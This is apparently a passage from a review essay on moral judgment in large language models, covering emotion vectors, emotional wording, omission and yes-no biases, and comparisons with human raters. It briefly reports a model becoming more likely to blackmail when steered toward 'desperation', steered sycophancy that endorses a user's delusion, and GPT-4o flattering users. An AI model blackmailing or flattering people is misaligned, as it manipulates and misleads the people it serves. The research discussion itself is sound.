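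The results on flattery are the closest to moral judgment. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely disagreed. With more "loving", it told the user to paint with intention rather than fear the gift. With less "calm", it said the user was having a breakdown and needed a psychiatrist at once. In general, more "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and less of them made it harsher. A developer who wanted a dispassionate judge couldn't get one by turning these vectors down, because that would make the judge harsher.

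### How much these states resemble emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't show that the model feels anything, and Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the same. The results do count against the stronger claim that nothing inside the model works the way an emotion does.

A sceptic could reply that the vectors only represent emotions, just as a novelist can represent a character's desperation without being desperate. Indeed, the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, of fictional characters and of the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues answer that a model does its work by playing the character of an assistant, so whatever it uses to represent characters also affects its own conduct. The steering experiments support them, because steering with the "desperate" vector made the model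 more likely to blackmail, whereas representing a character's desperation doesn't normally change how a novelist behaves. Steering is artificial, but even without it, the "desperate" vector was more active on the versions of the blackmail test that produced more blackmail. This is weaker evidence, because there were only six versions.

The states differ from human emotions in how long they last, which matters for a judge. Marta's irritation after a bad night can last all day, but the team found no lasting emotional state in the model. The vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, although the model can refer back to earlier parts of the text. A model that reads about the ashes in a new conversation therefore carries over no irritation from a previous one. Earlier passages in the same conversation can still have an effect. The model's activity on the same sentence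 about an anniversary party differed depending on whether the user had earlier said their marriage was going badly or well.

The model seems to have learned its emotion vectors mostly from human writing, because some representation of anger makes it easier to predict what an angry customer will write next. The vectors' pattern of activity was similar before and after the model was trained as an assistant, though that training made "gloomy" and "brooding" more active and "playful" and "spiteful" less active.

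None of these experiments asked the model to judge a third person's conduct. Researchers could steer a model with the "angry" vector while it rates the story of the ashes and a few hundred others, much as psychologists used foul smells to induce disgust. They should also try random vectors of the same size, since any disturbance might change the ratings. If only the "angry" vector made the verdicts harsher, that would be good evidence that something like anger can influence a model's moral judgment.

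### Emotional words in the story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, studied moral verdicts, but they added emotion to the situations being judged, not to the models judging them. They took 4,678 short descriptions of disputed conduct from a Reddit forum and had GPT-5.1 write two versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. For example, someone bought a pedigree puppy instead of adopting a shelter dog, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was from 1 to 7.

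They also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, from a set of test questions called ETHICS. The claims come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, because it is her birthday, because his brother has died, or because she cheated on him. Saim and Jiang gave all four claims the same emotion and counted a reversal when it changed which pair had the higher average rating.

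| | Change in rating, positive emotion | Change in rating, negative emotion | Reversals, positive emotion | Reversals, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |
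| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Four human raters | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested | not tested |

The changes in rating are for the Reddit descriptions, and the reversals are for the claims about what people deserve. One small model had the highest reversal rate, 20% of groups, while the most capable models reversed their order in only 3% or 4%. Even these figures may overstate the effect, because they include any reversals in which the emotion corrected a wrong order.

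Some of the changes in rating may not be mistakes. One of Saim and Jiang's templates begins "Out of [emotion]", which gives the person's motive. If the man scattered the ashes in the park out of disgust for his friend, Marta could reasonably judge him more harshly than if he did it out of grief. Remorse raised the ratings in most models, presumably because it suggests that a person knows he did wrong, and all four human raters responded to it in the same way. The reversals are harder to defend, because a woman's joy has no obvious bearing on whether her birthday or her infidelity is the better reason to expect dinner.

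The instructions may have encouraged the models to change their ratings, since each model had to consider how much the added emotion changed the act's acceptability and write a sentence comparing the new version with the original.

Saim and Jiang compared the models with only four human raters, who judged 100 of the Reddit descriptions and none of the claims about desert. They conclude that people don't show the systematic shift they found in models, but one rater followed the models' usual pattern, and another's ratings rose by 0.85 with negative emotions. The raters' average changes were also about as large as GPT-5.1's. The comparison suggests that small models overreact to emotional words, but it gives little reason to think that the best models react more than people do.

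Saim and Jiang suggest that models learn to link emotion with approval from text written by people whose judgments were emotional. That would be a case of the inheritance objection. However, if people don't judge this way, the models can't simply have copied human verdicts. Perhaps people mention joy more often when they describe something good, and a small model associates the word with approval even where a careful reader would ignore it.

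### A preference for inaction and for the word "no"

Other biases in models have no obvious connection with emotional language. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set a person's own interests against a group's, such as whether to save water in a drought.

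People often show *omission bias*, a preference for letting harm happen over causing it by acting. The models showed it more strongly. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps others.

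A deontologist may object to calling this a bias, since many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that anyone who wants to remove cognitive biases from a model must first decide which ones, if any, it should keep. But respect for moral rules can't fully explain the preference for inaction in Cheung and colleagues' study. The models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, and actions such as quitting a job don't usually harm anyone.

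The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of the question. A model with this *yes-no bias* may say no when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and also when asked whether to stay. 404 Media gives the average gap between "yes" and "no" answers as 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. At least half of that gap must be error, because leaving and staying can't both be the wrong choice if one is better than the other. So at least about 17% of the worst model's answers were mistaken, compared with at least about 2% of people's. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as an exception to the tendency to say no.

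The bias toward "no" isn't specific to moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks and found the opposite. In English, replacing the neutral options "A" and "B" with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. The version trained only to predict text didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases came from the training that was supposed to make the model behave well. Dolan quotes Maier as saying that people's ratings of a model's replies aren't enough to detect such problems. A rater who sees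 one cautious "no" may well approve of it, but can't tell from that reply that the model's answer to the opposite question is also "no".

The comparison covers only one family of models, but The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study with similar results. In that study, training models as assistants made them worse at reproducing human behaviour, while the Centaur model matched people much better, even on new tasks.

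### Whether newer models have lost these biases

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, a model may be drawn to the word "no", to whichever option is printed last, or to rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these separately. For each dilemma, the basic measure is

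b = P(model supports the act when "yes" supports it) − P(model supports the act when "no" supports it)

Someone who answers "no" to everything has a b of 0 − 1 = −1, and someone without the bias has a b of 0.

With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average b of −0.91 when "yes" was printed first and about −0.49 when "no" was printed first. The midpoint, −0.70, measures the model's bias toward the word "no", and the remaining −0.21 in the "yes"-first format measures its bias toward the last option. If approving and opposing are the only possibilities, at least 45% of the model's answers in that format were wrong.

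This was mostly a problem with the answer format. When models instead rated the two courses of action on numerical scales, their positions stayed fairly stable across scales and wordings, and agreed well with the decisions they wrote in their own words (the typical correlation was 0.87). To get a moral verdict from a model, it is therefore better to let it write a sentence or two than to ask for a yes or no.

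GPT-5.6-Luna had nearly the opposite problem. Its b was only −0.08 with reasoning off, so it would have passed the usual test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model showed a pull of +0.42 towards affirming the question. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. In a yes-or-no format, a pull towards the word "no" can hide a pull towards affirming.

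Every model showed at least one of these biases in every setting tested, and neither newer nor larger models were reliably better. Claude Opus 5 came close to having none when it reasoned at length, but with reasoning off it tended to choose particular words, positions and labels. So the yes-no bias has changed form since 2025 but hasn't clearly shrunk. Huang didn't measure omission bias, so it's unclear whether newer models still have it. Saim and Jiang's results suggest that sensitivity to emotional words declines as models become more capable, though even the best models they tested date from 2025.

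### Biases with and without an emotional origin

Some of what models do may well come from human feeling. *A moral Turing test* found that two old GPT-3.5 models, like people, were less approving of sacrificing someone when the harm was personal, as in the footbridge case. If Greene is right that an emotional alarm produces this pattern in people, the models reproduced the judgments it causes, perhaps from text about the same dilemmas, and they could have done so without having such an alarm themselves.

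The yes-no bias probably isn't a remnant of human emotion, because people hardly show it and the version of Llama trained only on text lacked it. The origin of omission bias is less clear. People have it, but that version of Llama didn't show it strongly, even though it had learned from what people write. The preference for inaction may have come from raters who liked cautious advice, perhaps partly because they feared giving bad advice themselves, but nobody has tested this.

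Researchers could investigate where a model's biases come from by giving the same cases to people, to the model before its assistant training and to the same model afterwards. A bias in all three would probably come from human writing, and one that appeared only after the assistant training would probably come from that training. To test whether emotion was involved in either kind of bias, they could check whether the bias is strongest in the cases that people find most upsetting. A tendency to choose the last option on a list probably wouldn't be strongest in those cases, and a model could have that tendency even if it felt nothing and had no functional emotions.

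## What comparisons of models with people have shown

A model could have all the biases described so far and still judge better than people, who have biases of their own. Most researchers who have compared the two directly have measured success by how often a model gives the same verdict as the majority of people. Others have tested how well models and people find moral themes in a text, or have asked people whose moral advice is better. The models in the studies below date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

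### Agreement with the majority

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, published in August 2026, three people from a pool of five judged each of 500 short cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the cases. Any two of the people agreed 88% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first compares a model with a majority and the second compares individuals, so we can't conclude from them that the models did as well as another person would have.

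If all three annotators answered every question, pairwise agreement of 88% means that they were unanimous on about 82% of cases and split two to one on the rest. The average annotator was therefore in the majority about 94% of the time, more often than any of the models. That comparison is unfair to the models because an annotator's own vote helps to make the majority. A fairer measure is how often a model agreed with a single annotator, which the same figures imply was between 82% and 90% of the time. The models therefore probably agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

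The annotators and the models also chose reasons for many of their verdicts from a fixed list. In one case, someone says he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across all the cases about duties and excuses, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), and the leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57%). The moral principle annotators named most often in these cases was promise-keeping. The models named it much less often and named harm, respect and justice more often.

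A model and a person who condemn the same act for different reasons may disagree about new cases. Suppose a model condemns the man with the ashes for showing his friend disrespect, while Marta condemns him for breaking his promise. If he had held a beautiful ceremony in the park, the model might excuse him, but Marta might still condemn him because he had promised to go to the lake.

However, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict, and people didn't agree much about reasons either. On a scale from 0 (no principles in common) to 1 (the same principles), two annotators' choices in the duty cases overlapped by 0.27 on average, and an annotator's and a model's overlapped by nearly as much, 0.24. The leading models agreed more with one another, with an overlap of 0.48.

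### Cases that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared each model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with people's on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, putting each dilemma to the model many times. The models came close to people on dilemmas where at least 90% of people agreed, and the gap widened as opinion became more divided. For OpenAI's models, the gap averaged 0.25 overall and about 0.34 where people split almost evenly. On those dilemmas, the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

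This may not be a serious failing, because the researchers compared one model with a crowd. If Marta judged the same dilemma 30 times, she would mostly repeat herself, so her answers would also be far from those of an evenly split crowd. If such a dilemma has a correct answer, a judge who always gave it would differ from the crowd by 0.5, the largest gap possible with an even split. A small gap is desirable in a model meant to represent the range of opinion, but it isn't evidence of good judgment.

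The models' explanations also drew on fewer values. The ten values that models cited most made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and less than 6% of people's. A judge who thinks mainly about autonomy may well overlook other considerations. But this, too, compares a few models with many people, and one person's explanations might draw on just as few values.

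Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, report that some models are more certain than people, and call them overconfident. They surveyed 132 people about 20 dilemmas over whether to follow or break a moral rule. On 12 of the 20, between 30% and 70% of the people who read the basic version chose to break the rule. Recent Claude and GPT models answered each question 60 times, and each model's answers fell within that range on at most four dilemmas. But Sauter and Schirmer treated everyone in the survey as a single respondent, and an even split could mean that half of the people were certain of one answer and half were certain of the other. To compare a model's certainty with a person's, researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly, or ask them how sure they are.

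In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu asked four models to rate how hard they found each decision. Some decisions set two serious moral values against each other, such as workers' safety and the environment. Others involved only ordinary goods, such as higher pay and a shorter commute. In an earlier study, people had rated the moral conflicts as harder. The models on average rated both kinds as about equally hard, but they varied a great deal. GPT-4o rated the moral conflicts as harder, as people had, in 87% of its trials, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 7%.

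Sauter and Schirmer mainly studied what changes a verdict. They changed their dilemmas by spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describing someone's suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. All three changes made people more willing to break the rule. Family had the largest effect (12 percentage points) and consequences the smallest (8 points), whereas most of the 22 models responded most to consequences. Whether someone prefers the models' pattern or people's may depend on whether they think that everyone's interests count equally or that we owe more to our own children. Sauter and Schirmer told people to go with their gut feeling, so the survey is a poor guide to what people would say after reflection.

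### Finding moral themes in a text

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared three models with nearly 700 human annotators on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and extracts from news articles. The task was to mark which of five moral themes each text expressed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. When a theme was present, people missed it 53% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the models. When it was absent, people reported it anyway 10% of the time, and the models did so 16% of the time. One way to combine the two kinds of error is

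balanced accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false-alarm rate) / 2

which gives about 69% for people and 82% for the models. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators.

No answer key exists for these texts, so Skorski and Landowska inferred the correct labels from the annotators' own. Their statistical method estimates how often each annotator misses a theme and how often she reports one that isn't there, and it weights her labels accordingly. Suppose that a fifth of texts express care, and that each of three annotators notices it half the time and reports it wrongly 2% of the time. If only one of them reports it in a particular text, the method compares two probabilities:

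care is present, and only she reports it: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

care is absent, and only she reports it: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.015

The chance that the text expresses care is therefore 0.025 divided by 0.040, or about 62%, even though two of the three annotators saw none. Unlike a majority vote, this method allows for the possibility that most of the annotators were wrong.

Skorski and Landowska's method may also have made the models look better than they were, because it treated each model as an extra annotator, so the model's own labels helped determine the answers it was scored against. Those labels had a lot of influence for the news extracts, which had only about 1.3 human annotations each. However, an independent expert reviewed a selection of texts in which a model had found many more themes than people had, and agreed with the model in most cases.

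Even a perfect score on this task wouldn't show good moral judgment. In one of Skorski and Landowska's examples, a writer says that marriage is sacred and needs protection from secular corruption. A reader can correctly label this "sanctity" whether or not she agrees with it. If a pamphlet defends slavery by appealing to the authority of masters, a model can correctly label it "authority" without judging whether slavery is wrong. Judging an act takes more than recognizing what a writer cares about, because the judge has to decide what matters in the situation and how much, often when nobody has put it into words.

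### Ratings of moral advice

Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can pick out what matters in a situation. In their first experiment, six models and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 published stories, and 590 raters compared the answers in pairs. None of the models did significantly worse than the lay people on any question. When asked which features of the story mattered morally, GPT-4o had about a 58% chance of beating a lay person's answer. The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories that buried the important details among irrelevant ones. Three models did significantly worse than lay people at picking out what mattered, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of winning was about 41%. Both experiments somewhat favored the lay people, because the team chose the best of several human answers to each story but took each model's first.

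The best-known comparison is a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, which, as Hubbard and colleagues report, found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. An earlier comparison was the modified moral Turing test that Aharoni and colleagues published in 2024. Alan Turing had proposed that a machine passes for intelligent if people can't tell its answers from a person's, and in the moral version people try to tell which moral evaluations a human wrote. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar count seven studies that use some form of moral Turing test, and say that several of them report ratings for models at least as high as those for people.

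Ratings are more relevant than guesses about authorship, since a judge could be easy to recognise as a machine and still be right. But ratings only measure what the raters consider good advice. In the society that approves of slavery, an adviser who defended it would get higher ratings than an abolitionist. Raters can also respond to style, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced their raters. People may also like advice that tells them what they want to hear. Hubbard and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that did well against the columnist, after users complained that it flattered them.

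Kilov and colleagues' second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, and the raters scored these no higher than the lay people's. Philosophers may be no better than other people at this task, or they may be better and the raters couldn't tell. The ratings fit both explanations, so they can't show whether GPT-4o gave better advice than the columnist or only advice that readers liked more. The raters also didn't agree closely. On average, 72% or 73% chose the more popular answer in a pair, and with about ten raters per pair, random choices would give a little over 60%.

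### Why agreement can't reveal a better judge

Suppose researchers score judges on 100 cases, each with two possible verdicts, and the majority's verdict is correct in 90 of them. The researchers don't know which 90, so they count every departure from the majority as an error. Here is how four judges would do:

| Judge | Correct where the majority is right (90 cases) | Correct where the majority is wrong (10 cases) | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
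|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| Copier of the majority | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Judge A | 89 | 10 | 99% | 89% |
| Judge B | 79 | 0 | 79% | 89% |

The perfect judge scores ten points below the copier, who gets full marks. Judges A and B get the same score, although A is nearly perfect and B makes 21 mistakes. The leading models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* scored about the same as A and B, so if the majority was right 90% of the time, the models' true accuracy could be from about 79% to 99%. The paper treats the majority as a convenient point of comparison, not as the moral truth.

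With two possible verdicts, the relation is

accuracy of judge = accuracy of majority + justified departures − mistaken departures

where each departure counts as a share of the cases. A judge is better than the majority if more than half of its departures are justified. An agreement test can't detect this, because it counts how often a judge departs from the majority without asking who was right.

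Kilov and colleagues make the same point about mathematics, where a system that predicted people's answers would repeat common errors, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. This is not a problem for moral judgment if the majority's opinion is the standard of correctness, but then no judge can be better than the majority.

Skorski and Landowska's method partly avoids the problem, since it can favor a minority's verdict. But it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If researchers used it on the free adults' verdicts in the slave society, the result would be near certainty that slavery was all right.

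### Testing competence and reasonableness

All these comparisons measure what May calls moral performance. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, May and colleagues call for tests of moral competence, which depends on the considerations behind an output. A model trained on everything published about trolley cases could perform well on them without being morally competent.

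According to the UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues want to prevent models from relying on memorised answers by writing questions that no model has seen and that make it hard to guess what the examiner wants to hear. One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Examiners would then vary the details of each question to check that the verdict changes only when it should. If a man lies to his wife, it should matter that he is keeping her surprise party secret, but not whether he lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. Examiners would also repeat each question in different words and formats. Haas and colleagues suggest that different cultures may need separate tests because their customs differ.

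A test like this could show that a model is better than its examiners at ignoring details they consider irrelevant. For example, the colour of the urn might sometimes affect the examiners' verdicts on the ashes but never affect the model's. But the examiners decide which details matter. In the slave society, they would expect a verdict on forced labour to depend on whether the worker was a slave, and they would mark down a model that condemned forced labour in both cases.

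Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed scored models against a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. They think this is usually a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, they would judge models by what we expect of one another in a society with many moral views. On their account, a reasonable judge gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. They would also check whether a model's verdict was really based on its stated reasons, which none of the 69 papers had done.

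These tests would be fairer to a judge that disagrees with the majority on a question where reasonable people differ. They wouldn't help a judge that is right when all its examiners are wrong, since people also decide which verdicts are acceptable. An abolitionist's verdict might well fall outside the range that slaveholders thought reasonable.

Snoswell and colleagues would assess a model's reasoning by breaking it into steps and comparing each step with what human experts do. This brings back the scoring problem. If the experts are right on 95% of steps, and their errors are independent across steps, a perfect judge will match them on every step of a five-step argument only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). But breaking the reasoning into steps also makes disagreements easier to settle, because people can often check a step they wouldn't have thought of themselves. If the model points out that the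 road to the lake was open all month, the examiners can look it up and change their verdict.

Researchers could therefore show the examiners the model's reasons whenever the examiners disagree with its verdict, and count it in the model's favour if they change their minds. But a persuasive model could win people over even when it was wrong. To reduce this risk, researchers could have the model make the strongest case it can for each verdict and see which one people still accept a month later.

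Another approach is to score people and models against judges who have more information. Researchers would choose cases on which nearly everyone agrees once they know a certain fact, then replace that fact with clues. For example, the story might mention only in passing that the man spent a weekend fishing at the lake before he scattered the ashes in the park. People and models would both judge this version, and researchers would compare their verdicts with those of people who had been told outright that he went there. A model could beat ordinary readers by making better use of the clues. But if the fully informed people were mistaken, researchers would count their mistaken verdict as correct.
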